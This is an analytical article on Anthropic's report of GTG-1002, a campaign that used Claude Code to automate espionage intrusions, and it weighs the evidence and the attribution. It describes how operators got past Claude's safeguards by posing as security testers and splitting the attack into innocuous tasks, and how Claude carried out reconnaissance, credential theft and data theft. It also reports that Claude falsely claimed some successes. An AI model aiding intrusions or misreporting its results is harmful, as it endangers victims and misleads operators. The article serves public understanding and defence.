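# Anthropic's November 2025 report of an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign

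## What Anthropic said happened

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, reported that a group of hackers had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out most of the steps in attempted break-ins at about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored, labelled it GTG-1002, and called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines GTG as Generative Threat Group, the company's internal designation for people it has observed abusing AI.

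This account comes from Anthropic's own statements in three documents. The fullest is Anthropic's 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes the operation phase by phase. The company published a shorter post for general readers under the same title (2025) on the same day. It corrected the post a day later to say that the attack made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, rather than thousands per second. The third document, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), is the printed record of a hearing before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 17 December 2025. It contains the written statement and sworn testimony of Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how people could misuse the company's models.

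### Agents, tools and the usual course of an intrusion

An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next step with only occasional human input. An ordinary chatbot can explain how to examine a network, but a person still has to do it. An agent with the right software can examine the network itself and continue based on what it finds. Claude Code is an agent built for programmers. Graham described it to the subcommittees as a product that enables Claude to write and execute code autonomously.

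Models usually connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines MCP as an open standard for communication between large language models and external systems, and compares it to USB-C, a single plug that fits many devices. A model can use MCP to operate a web browser, query a database or start a network scanner, none of which is specific to hacking.

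Spies who break into computer networks generally work in stages. They start with reconnaissance, picking a target and studying it from outside to learn which machines are exposed to the internet and what software they run. Next they look for a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended) and use it to get into a first machine. That machine rarely holds what they came for, so they gather credentials, such as passwords, keys and certificates, and use them to reach other systems in the same network. Security specialists call this lateral movement. Finally they find the valuable data and copy it out, which is called exfiltration. They often leave themselves a way back in, because they gain most when the victim never notices the break-in.

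In penetration testing, a client pays a security firm to test its defences, and the firm goes through many of the same stages with the same tools. A request to scan a server or check a password looks much the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed to it, and GTG-1002 exploited this.

### The attack framework

To use Claude Code in its attacks, the group first wrote its own software, which Anthropic calls an attack framework. The framework split an attack into small technical jobs, passed them to separate copies of Claude, collected the results and tracked each intrusion's progress. Several MCP servers linked Claude to the tools it needed, including a browser, code-analysis software and machines where it could run commands remotely. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's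 threat intelligence team, called building this framework the hardest part of the system and the part that took intensive human work. Once it was built, an operator could start an attack by entering a target and clicking a button.

Anthropic's report is not quite consistent about where the coordination happened. One paragraph describes Claude as the orchestrator, breaking a complex attack into tasks for subordinate copies of itself. The next describes Claude as a component of a larger automated system, in which the surrounding software keeps the records and moves the operation from phase to phase. Both descriptions may be partly true, since a program can use a model to plan and still keep the records itself. But the difference affects how much of the planning to credit to the model and how much to the people who wrote the software.

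### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. Graham described it to Congress in three steps, and the phases overlap in places, so the numbering is best read as a way to sort the work, not as a strict timetable.

Human operators chose the targets and entered the name of each organisation or network. The framework then set Claude to work on several targets in parallel. Anthropic rates Claude's own part in this phase as minimal. The operators also had to get past Claude's training in this phase, which is meant to make it refuse harmful requests. They posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms doing defensive testing. Because the framework had already split the attack into separate tasks and gave them to Claude without their wider purpose, each one looked harmless.

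Claude did nearly everything during reconnaissance, the second phase. It catalogued hundreds of services and connection points across the targets' systems, examined how their logins worked and listed possible weaknesses, keeping a separate record for each organisation. In one successful intrusion, it also mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other high-value systems. The humans gave the initial direction and reviewed the results. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude returned a list of the assets it had found and did not move on to penetration testing until a person had reviewed it.

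Claude next identified a vulnerability, researched it, wrote code to exploit it, checked that the code would work and wrote up its findings. A human operator read the findings and decided whether to go ahead. After approval, Claude used the exploit to get in and began to explore the target's systems. In Anthropic's example, this took one to four hours of activity by Claude and two to ten minutes of the operator's time.

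In the fourth phase, credentials and lateral movement, Claude collected passwords and certificates from the systems it had reached, tried them on others, and worked out which systems each credential opened and with what level of privilege. The human role in this phase is less clear. In its general description of the operation, Anthropic says a person had to authorise the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In its description of this phase, it mentions only that a person reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". Under the second description, Claude could have moved through a network without approval until it reached such a system.

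Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, the operators directed Claude to query databases, extract their contents, pick out proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. In a second example, involving a single database, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted account records, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and summarised them. This took two to six hours. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the summary and approving the final selection of data to take.

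*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis by Anthropic staff, says that Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of proprietary records, along with internal documents on system architecture, and that a human then directed the final download to the attackers' machine. This doesn't quite match the November example, in which the download comes before the human review. The two passages may describe different victims or different copies of the data. Anthropic has consistently said that a person made the last decision about what left the network.

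The sixth phase, documentation and handoff, ran alongside the other five. Claude kept structured notes on the services it discovered, the credentials and data it took, and the methods it used. The notes let the group resume after an interruption, pass work between operators and decide what to do next. Anthropic also wrote that the group seems to have handed its continuing access to other teams once the first intrusions met their goals, but it did not describe the evidence for this.

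Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations, the hands-on steps of the intrusions. It also said that Claude sometimes claimed successes that had not happened, so the operators had to check its results.

### Targets and results

The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries. Anthropic named four sectors (large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies) but none of the victims. According to the report, Anthropic's investigators confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". Graham said in his written statement that most of the attempts had failed. None of the three documents includes an exact count.

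Press coverage sometimes reported attempted breaches as successful ones. CyberScoop's article opens by saying Anthropic claimed that the group used Claude to breach at least thirty organisations, but Anthropic never claimed this. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner spoke of an attack on American organisations, but Graham's statement said the targets were among "foreign governments and global companies" and identified no American victim.

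Anthropic has disclosed little about the successful intrusions. In November it wrote that the group had gained access to confirmed high-value targets, including major technology corporations and government agencies. The following June, Guru and colleagues wrote of compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries". The mention of critical infrastructure need not mean new victims, because the US government counts information technology, finance and chemicals as critical infrastructure, and all three were on the original list of sectors.

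The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which anyone can download and many defenders use. Its own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude and to each other. Graham told the subcommittees that the campaign had applied existing methods at scale and produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic saw this as a reason for more concern, arguing that an attacker who needs only common tools and a good way of coordinating them is easy to imitate.

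### Detection and response

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. According to Graham's written statement, this was within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity, so that activity would have begun in early September or at the very end of August. The two-week figure excludes the time the group had spent building its framework and setting up accounts before the first confirmed attack.

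Anthropic runs classifiers, which are automated systems that flag suspicious use of its models, and YARA rules, a standard way for security analysts to describe patterns of malicious activity. One of these systems raised an alert, and human investigators took over. Magaziner asked why it had taken about two weeks. Graham answered that the group had hidden the origin of its traffic behind a private network, split the attack into components that each looked benign, and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. His written statement adds that the group spread the components over many accounts, so an investigator looking at any single account would have seen only a fragment of the operation.

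Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. Its analysts used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amounts of data from the investigation. The company also shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers with which it has agreements to share threat information. It improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early. It published its report about seven weeks after those ten days.

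### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as an escalation from a case in its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). That report describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid, rather than locking their files as ransomware gangs do. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay and drafted the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", a term for using a coding agent to carry out operations on victims' networks.

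The extortion case closely resembled the GTG-1002 campaign. The extortionist had also falsely told Claude that the work was authorised security testing, and Claude had also done reconnaissance, gathered credentials, moved through networks and sorted what it took. Anthropic said in November that humans were still closely involved and directing the operations in the earlier case, but stepped in much less often in the espionage campaign, despite its larger scale.

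Anthropic's statements from August make that contrast look less sharp. The August report describes Claude making "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to penetrate networks and which data to take. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein telling *The Verge* at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Read literally, these descriptions give Claude more authority than the November report does, in which humans decide strategy and Claude handles tactics. GTG-1002's larger scale is also open to question, since it had more targets but the extortionist may well have had more victims.

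The evidence is stronger for a difference in the software around the model. The extortionist used Claude Code with a file of standing instructions. GTG-1002 had written a system that ran many copies of Claude against several targets at once, carried results from one phase to the next, and brought in a human operator mainly to approve the next phase.

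## How much of the work the AI did

Anthropic's full report estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, based on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At the peak, requests came at several per second for sustained periods, faster than anyone could type them. The operators also fed Claude far more data than it wrote back as text. Anthropic inferred that Claude was analysing the stolen material itself, since explaining it to a person would have produced much more text. Anthropic's post for general readers added that people had to step in at only "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

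Graham gave Anthropic's preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator, according to the hearing record of the House Committee on Homeland Security. Klein had given CyberScoop the same number a month earlier. He said Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic because it still needed an operator.

People who argue about the 80 to 90 percent figure are often arguing about different things. Some mean the share of the total work that Claude carried out. Others mean independence of judgement, which is whether Claude chose what to do next or followed a sequence people had set. Still others mean added capability, which is whether Claude let the group do anything it could not have done with ordinary tools and staff. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a network scanner does nearly all the labour of a scan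 but exercises no judgement, and an agent might choose every step of a break-in that a competent person with a few scripts could have managed just as well.

### What the percentage measures

The full report alone contains two versions of the figure. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work", while the operators supplied 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". These are shares of different things, even though they add up to a hundred, because total effort also includes non-tactical work such as choosing targets and writing the attack framework.

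The general post restated Claude's share as a share of the whole campaign. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, the reporter noted the change but could not tell whether Anthropic had simply reworded the same claim. Graham then gave two more versions at the hearing. He told the members that the group had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work that previously required humans. In his written statement, he counted campaign tasks instead, and said that in the remaining 10 to 20 percent, operators reviewed Claude's output and directed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, gave the figure as 80 to 90 percent of the effort involved in an intrusion.

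Claude's share can change a great deal depending on which work is included in the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude ran for 300 hours, the operators spent 15 hours reviewing its results, and programmers spent 300 hours building the framework. Claude would have done 95 percent of the tactical work but just under half of the work in the whole campaign. Graham's spoken version has a different problem, because software has scanned networks for decades and most of the scanning did not previously require humans. Scanning counts as tactical work, but arguably not as labour that Claude took over from people.

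Anthropic has not said what unit of work it used to measure the AI's share, what it counted as a task, or how many tasks there were. The range stays the same while the description of what it is a percentage of changes, which suggests that different people have worded one rough internal estimate differently. "Tactical operations" is probably the safest wording. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that it could see only the group's use of Claude. It could not observe the hours that people spent away from Claude, so it could not directly measure total effort.

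### The two timed examples

Anthropic published how long the operator and Claude each spent on two tasks, exploiting a vulnerability and extracting a database. The shares below are the operator's time divided by their combined time.

| Work | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share, shortest times | Operator's share, longest times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3.2% | 4.0% |
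| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4.0% | 5.3% |

On these figures, people accounted for about 3 to 5 percent of the time, well below the published 10 to 20 percent. The calculation assumes that short reviews followed short runs and long reviews followed long ones. If the slowest reviews had followed the fastest runs, the operator's share would be 14 percent in both examples, within the published range. That pairing is unlikely, because a longer run normally gives the operator more to read. Anthropic's estimate was therefore probably not based on clock time alone.

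Counting steps comes closer to Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20 percent for the human share. Anthropic's first example lists fourteen actions by Claude and two by the operator, who reviews the findings and approves the exploit, so the operator's share is 12.5 percent. The second lists nine actions by Claude and two by the operator, or 18 percent. Graham's written statement also refers to tasks. But the lists are illustrations, and "maps attack surface" could be divided into five actions or merged with the scan before it, so the match is at best a hint about how Anthropic arrived at its number.

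Anthropic also said that Claude did the reconnaissance in a fraction of the time a team of human hackers would have needed. If the percentage referred to the hours people would have needed to do the same work, Claude's share in these examples would be higher than 95 to 97 percent.

The examples leave out a lot of human work, though. Neither includes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part, or keeping its servers and connections running. The few minutes of review also seem short for checking whether a password worked, since Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened. And both examples describe attacks that made progress, while most of the group's attempts failed. An operator may have spent longer on a target where Claude kept getting stuck, or given up on it immediately.

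The more often the group used the framework, the less the work of building it adds to the human share. Its programmers built it once, and the operators then ran it against about thirty targets. If they had attacked three hundred, the building work per target would have fallen by nine-tenths. A percentage for the September campaign is therefore a poor guide to how much human work the next campaign would have needed.

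The ten-person estimate doesn't give the percentage much independent support. If Claude does 90 percent of the work and an operator does the rest, doing it all by hand would take ten such operators. If Claude does 80 percent, it would take five. The two figures look like the same estimate expressed in two ways, and Graham offered the percentage as an example of what he meant by the ten-person team. The timed examples would give a team of roughly twenty to thirty people, even if Claude worked no faster than a person. Anthropic may have allowed for labour that the examples omit, or ten may be a round number. The estimate also assumes a team working by hand, although a real team would have automated some of the work with scripts.

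### What the request rate shows

Anthropic corrected the peak rate in its general post from thousands of requests per second to several per second. At three requests per second, a thousand requests take more than five minutes instead of less than one second. Technology Magazine (2026) was still printing the original figure in January.

The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing instructions into a chat window. Anthropic argued that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The tempo rules out one kind of interactive assistance, in which a hacker asks Claude for a command, runs it, and reports the result, but it cannot show that Claude was deciding what to do. Ordinary scanners send hundreds or thousands of probes per second without AI, and a simple script can send requests to a language model as fast as the provider accepts them.

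The peak request rate may mostly reflect the scale of the operation, meaning how many copies of Claude the group's framework started and ran at once. Thirty copies that each made one request every ten seconds would together make three per second, so no single copy needed to work quickly.

Anthropic also reported a "substantial" disparity between the amount of data Claude took in and the amount of text it wrote. This fits Anthropic's account that Claude was reading stolen records and keeping only what looked valuable. However, coding agents usually take in much more than they write, even in legitimate work, because the software sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new request, along with any files or program output. Anthropic didn't give the ratio for the campaign or for ordinary use of Claude Code, so outsiders can't tell whether the disparity was unusual.

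### Who chose the next step

Better evidence of independent judgement came in June 2026, when Guru and colleagues described how Claude had moved through a victim's network. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server that let it relay commands into the organisation's internal cloud systems. There it collected keys and access tokens, which it used to reach other machines. They reported that Claude decided what to probe next without waiting for the operator and adapted when it found systems it had not anticipated, including one for signing software packages. A fixed script would normally fail on an unexpected system or skip it. If the description is accurate, Claude was making at least some of the choices that a human intruder makes.

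However, the description is a summary by Anthropic staff, and it doesn't fully separate what Claude decided from what the framework did. In November, Anthropic had written that the framework advanced the attack by sequencing Claude's responses and adapting later requests to the information found so far. By that account, software that people had written beforehand did some of the adapting.

People also made the most consequential decisions, from choosing the victims to settling what data to take. The four to six decision points per campaign seem to cover these. Anthropic uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the attack on a single target. The second meaning makes more sense here, since the whole operation involved about thirty targets. If each decision took 2 to 20 minutes, as in the timed examples, an operator would have spent eight minutes to two hours on a complete intrusion.

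At a decision point, an operator could also correct the work as well as authorise it. Klein told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks that Technology Magazine reprinted, that operators sometimes told Claude to stop, and sometimes said that a result didn't look right and asked whether it was sure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a hybrid in which AI coordinated the work under human direction. She thought it was closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy.

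Mitrokotsa's description is hard to reconcile with some of Anthropic's phrasing, such as "without substantial human intervention", but it fits the details Anthropic published. Claude seems to have had considerable discretion within a stage but little control over whether the next one began. Whether that counts as autonomy depends partly on how the word is defined.

Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that Claude could have performed so well. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, he asked why these attackers get what they want from the models 90 percent of the time, when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. If security professionals often find the same models obstructive or unreliable in legitimate testing, they have some reason to doubt that an attacker ran one for hours with a few minutes of supervision.

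Tentler partly misreads Anthropic's figure, which measures Claude's share of the work, not how often Claude complied or succeeded. An agent can do 90 percent of the work in an operation that mostly fails, as this one did. The group also put more effort into getting Claude to cooperate than an ordinary user would, using a cover story and a purpose-built framework, so a professional who types a request into a chat window and is refused has not run a comparable test.

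Some outside evidence suggests that agents could do this kind of work. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham before the House Committee on Homeland Security, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent competed with ten professional testers to find vulnerabilities in a live network. The agent outperformed nine of them, and 82 percent of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. This result makes Anthropic's account plausible but can't confirm what Claude did for GTG-1002. Tentler's question about compliance also remains partly unanswered, because Anthropic has not said how often Claude refused the group's requests or how many attempts it took to get past a refusal.

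### Whether the attackers gained a new capability

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that there was little new in the attacks. In a post that CyberScoop quoted, he wrote that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic largely concedes the point about the techniques, as Graham did before Congress. Its report describes the group's programming as focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities".

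Anthropic's reply is that the campaign was new because an AI agent linked familiar techniques into a working operation and applied them to many targets at once. The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues supports this. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but dozens of accounts rated as medium risk used a similar number to GTG-1002, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues concluded that GTG-1002 stood out because it used an AI agent to chain techniques together, from reconnaissance through to data theft, and not because of the number or type of techniques. Few other accounts used a model that far into an attack, and only 54 of the 832 used one for lateral movement.

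The study also gave GTG-1002 a risk score of 100 out of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to how the group orchestrated Claude. This score is weaker evidence than the comparison of techniques. Anthropic designed the scale, which gives more points to accounts that use agentic coding tools because these tools can automate actions. A group that ran its attacks through Claude Code would therefore score highly on that component even if the orchestration worked poorly.

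Some outside experts found the orchestration more important than the techniques. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial, but that critics who dismissed them for that reason were missing the point. He was worried because the AI had largely driven the coordination. Coates likewise told Congress that AI was reducing the time, cost and skill that existing types of threat require, rather than creating new ones.

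The sceptics' best argument is that attackers could already automate their work. Mitrokotsa thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, pointed out that state-backed groups have used automation for years, and considered Anthropic's account plausible in many parts but probably overstated. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which standard tools could have handled. According to PC Gamer, Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence accepted that the method speeds things up for a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lowers their labour costs, but denied that it meaningfully changes the threat.

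Rudis and Anthropic both think Claude saved labour, and neither thinks it invented a new form of attack. They disagree about whether a large enough saving amounts to a new capability. It can, if it lets a group attack targets it previously lacked the staff to pursue. To show that this happened here, Anthropic would need to compare the campaign with what the same group could do without Claude, and it has published no such comparison.

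GTG-1002 is a poor case for judging whether AI lets attackers do things they otherwise couldn't, because by Anthropic's account the group was well resourced and state-sponsored. Anthropic wrote that the framework gave the group a scale of operation typically associated with nation-states, but a state-sponsored group might have had that anyway, perhaps by hiring enough people to do the work. Saving labor matters more to attackers who could not hire those people. In September 2026 Anthropic described a single French-speaking activist who used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and who used it to break into at least four sites. Anthropic did not show that the activist would have failed without Claude, but the case is still better evidence of added capability than GTG-1002, which used familiar techniques with fewer staff.

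## Whether outsiders can check the account

Almost everything known about Claude's part in the campaign comes from Anthropic, because only Anthropic and the attackers have records of what Claude did. PC Gamer reported that Dan Tentler, who doubted the 90 percent figure, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign. Anthropic published no logs with its report.

Security companies rarely publish raw logs, but they usually give readers some other way to check an account of an attack. The most useful are indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the address of a server the attackers used, a web domain they registered, or a hash of a malicious file (a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it). Defenders can search their own records for these traces to find out whether the same attacker has reached them. A security specialist who writes as djnn,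 quoted by The Stack, said such reports also typically include the attackers' tools, their methods classified under MITRE ATT&CK, and recommendations. Readers also expect a report that blames a government to explain why.

The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published five weeks earlier about UTA0388, a group it believed was linked to China. Volexity also concluded with high confidence that UTA0388 was using language models. It published indicators and explained that it based this conclusion on the group's nonsensical decisions, the tempo of its attacks and the variety of its campaigns.

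### What the November report left out

Anthropic's report lists no indicators of compromise, names no victims and doesn't identify any of the scanners or password crackers the group used. Its most specific technical detail is that one break-in exploited a server-side request forgery vulnerability, a common type of flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests for them. A bank that read the report could not have worked out whether it was among the thirty targets unless Anthropic had contacted it.

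The report also gives no grounds for the attribution. In it, Anthropic stated as fact that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In its post for general readers, it claimed "high confidence", again without giving a reason. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out this gap within days.

Anthropic did have indicators. The group ran dedicated machines for its testing tools and used a callback system, in which a target's server contacts the attackers' machine if an exploit has worked. Klein told CyberScoop that the company was sharing indicators privately, adding that "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". The article gives no reason. GTG-1002 already knew it had been caught, because Anthropic had banned its accounts weeks before, so withholding the indicators probably did little to stop the group from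 abandoning its servers. Secrecy might still have protected an investigation by the authorities, or Anthropic's detection methods.

Publishing indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. A company that found one of the group's server addresses in its records would have had independent evidence of an attack, and other security firms could have compared the address with those of groups they already track. File hashes would have helped less, because the group mostly used tools that legitimate testers also download. Neither addresses nor hashes would show how much of the work Claude did. To judge that, outsiders would need material such as prompts, code samples and details of the failures, which Jen Easterly, the former US cybersecurity official, found missing.

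### Charges about motive

Kevin Beaumont, who had called the techniques off the shelf, also complained that the report contained no actionable intelligence. Others treated it as advertising. Kostas T, a security consultant quoted by The Stack, called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and the fix.

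After Senator Chris Murphy commented on the attack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to shape regulation to their own advantage. He accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta competed with Anthropic and had released models for anyone to download. Anthropic did not ask for new laws or discuss open-source models in the November report, although Graham brought policy requests to Congress a month later. A commercial or political motive could explain why Anthropic publicised the case and chose such dramatic wording, but it is not evidence that the attack didn't happen.

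The report also embarrassed Anthropic, which had to admit that attackers had got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude had invented some of its results. This makes it less likely that Anthropic fabricated the account outright. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic described the attack neutrally, because saying that Claude did the work of a team of hackers also advertises what Claude can do, and Anthropic ended the report by recommending AI for defence.

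The complaint about unnamed victims is the weakest of the criticisms, because an organisation that has just lost data to spies has good reasons to keep quiet, and publicity could invite further attacks. But confidentiality doesn't explain why the report leaves out indicators of compromise, since a list of the attackers' servers need not identify the victims.

### The evidence for a Chinese state link

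China denied the accusation the day after Anthropic made it. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about it at a briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was "not familiar with the specifics", but called the accusation groundless, said it had no evidence, and said China opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Lin gave no evidence against the accusation, although The Star's headline described it as "refuted by China".

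Lin was right that Anthropic had published no evidence for the attribution. His denial is weak evidence against it, though, because China responds the same way to far more detailed accusations. In March 2025, after the United States indicted 12 Chinese nationals over a series of hacking attacks, he also called the accusations groundless, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025).

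Anthropic formally set out its reasons for linking the group to China in December, in the written statement that accompanied Graham's sworn testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Graham cited technical evidence from the hidden network the group used to reach its Claude accounts, and said the targets matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party. The operators also kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

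Much of this was already public. In November Klein had told CyberScoop about the attackers' choice of targets, office hours, weekends off and pause during a Chinese holiday. He also mentioned overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose. Graham added that the attackers took lunch breaks and that the hidden network was a source of evidence.

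Anyone using these clues to identify the attacker has to distinguish between at least three possibilities: a Chinese government unit, a private contractor working for one, and an impostor who wanted to look Chinese.

The network could be the strongest clue. Graham said that the group controlled it, and an impostor would find it hard to operate from machines that belong to someone else's spies. The overlap Klein described would be strong evidence against an impostor if GTG-1002 used the same servers as earlier Chinese groups, but very weak evidence if they only rented from the same hosting company. Neither man said which it was. Even shared servers would not show whether the group was part of the government or a contractor, since a contractor might use the same servers as its government client.

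The targets are harder to judge without their names. Technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies interest most intelligence services, and the first three interest criminals too. A more specific pattern among the thirty targets could help identify the attacker, but only Anthropic and those it has briefed can look for one. Such a pattern could also come from an impostor copying published reports of earlier Chinese attacks, or from a contractor attacking whatever the client wanted.

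Working hours say little about location on their own, because Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone. Holidays narrow this down, but neither Graham nor Klein named one. The best-known candidate, China's National Day, falls on 1 October, after the ten days in which Anthropic mapped the campaign and banned the accounts. They may have meant another date, or had logs covering a longer period than the attacks. An impostor could fake the schedule cheaply, though only by stopping work for whole weekends in the hope that an investigator would notice. The schedule fits salaried staff, whether a ministry or a company pays them. (Visible lunch breaks also fit a system that regularly waited for people.)

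Anthropic's claim that the group handed access to other teams fits a contractor delivering to a client and a large agency with specialised units equally well. "State-sponsored" covers both, so Anthropic's attribution doesn't depend on which it was. The line between contractor and agency is often blurred. For example, only two of the 12 people in the March 2025 indictment were officials. Neither Graham nor Klein said which agency was behind GTG-1002, although Klein thought the targets suited the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

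Some sceptics asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build their own, which no American company could monitor. She concluded that "they did want to be seen", perhaps to send Washington a message. Her theory fits poorly with the group's efforts to hide. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that the group used Claude because American technology was the state of the art, which he credited to limits on China's access to advanced chips.

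If Anthropic has described the clues accurately, together they make a Chinese operation more likely than an impostor. Graham's oath makes deliberate invention less likely, since lying to Congress is a crime, but Anthropic could still have made an honest mistake in weighing the clues. No member at the hearing asked Graham how Anthropic knew that the group was Chinese.

### Independent confirmation

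As of early December 2026, no victim or security firm appears to have published its own evidence that the campaign did or didn't take place. No government appears to have published evidence that it did, and China's denial came from a spokesman who said he didn't know the details.

Some sources look like confirmation but repeat Anthropic's account. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" group and lists the techniques it used. It cites the same source for every technique, and its descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002*, a page in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes the campaign more cautiously, as one that Anthropic "reportedly" identified and a "purported" Chinese state-linked group "allegedly" carried out.

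Members of Congress treated the attack as established, but they were relying on Anthropic too. When Representative Dale Strong asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency had into such incidents, Graham said he wasn't familiar with the specifics. Anthropic has said it coordinated with "authorities" without saying which ones. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, gave legislators an example of hackers using AI. ExecutiveGov's summary of her remarks describes data extortion against government, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions, which matches Anthropic's August 2025 extortion case, not the espionage campaign.

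This silence is only weak evidence against Anthropic. Governments often keep such findings secret, and victims of espionage rarely benefit from announcing it. Anthropic's decision also made confirmation less likely, because a security firm outside its sharing agreements could have found traces of GTG-1002 on a client's network and had no way to recognise them.

Outside experts therefore had to judge the account largely by how plausible it sounded. Seun Ajao told Live Science that it contained "details which ring true", although he thought Anthropic had probably overstated the case. He pointed to the splitting of tasks to get past Claude's safeguards, the need to correct false findings, and the low number of successful break-ins. These details make the account credible but can't confirm it, because an informed reader would expect them in any such attack.

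### The September 2026 report

Anthropic disclosed much more in its September 2026 threat report. The report's main espionage case concerned a Russian-speaking group, GTG-20006, that had targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for the group, named its malware and gave the online handle of one operator. It also said that its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard. Other security researchers already use that name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

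Outsiders could compare parts of this account with findings Microsoft had published two months earlier on one of the group's methods, compromising hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's report and that security teams could use its indicators. The case weakens the argument that state hackers would avoid Claude for fear of being watched.

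Two differences between the cases may explain some of the change. The Russian group wrote its own malware, which leaves more distinctive traces than the common tools GTG-1002 used. Microsoft had also already exposed part of the operation, so Anthropic risked less by publishing. Anthropic still named no victims. Microsoft's findings support the account of the hotel attacks but can't show how much of the work Claude did.

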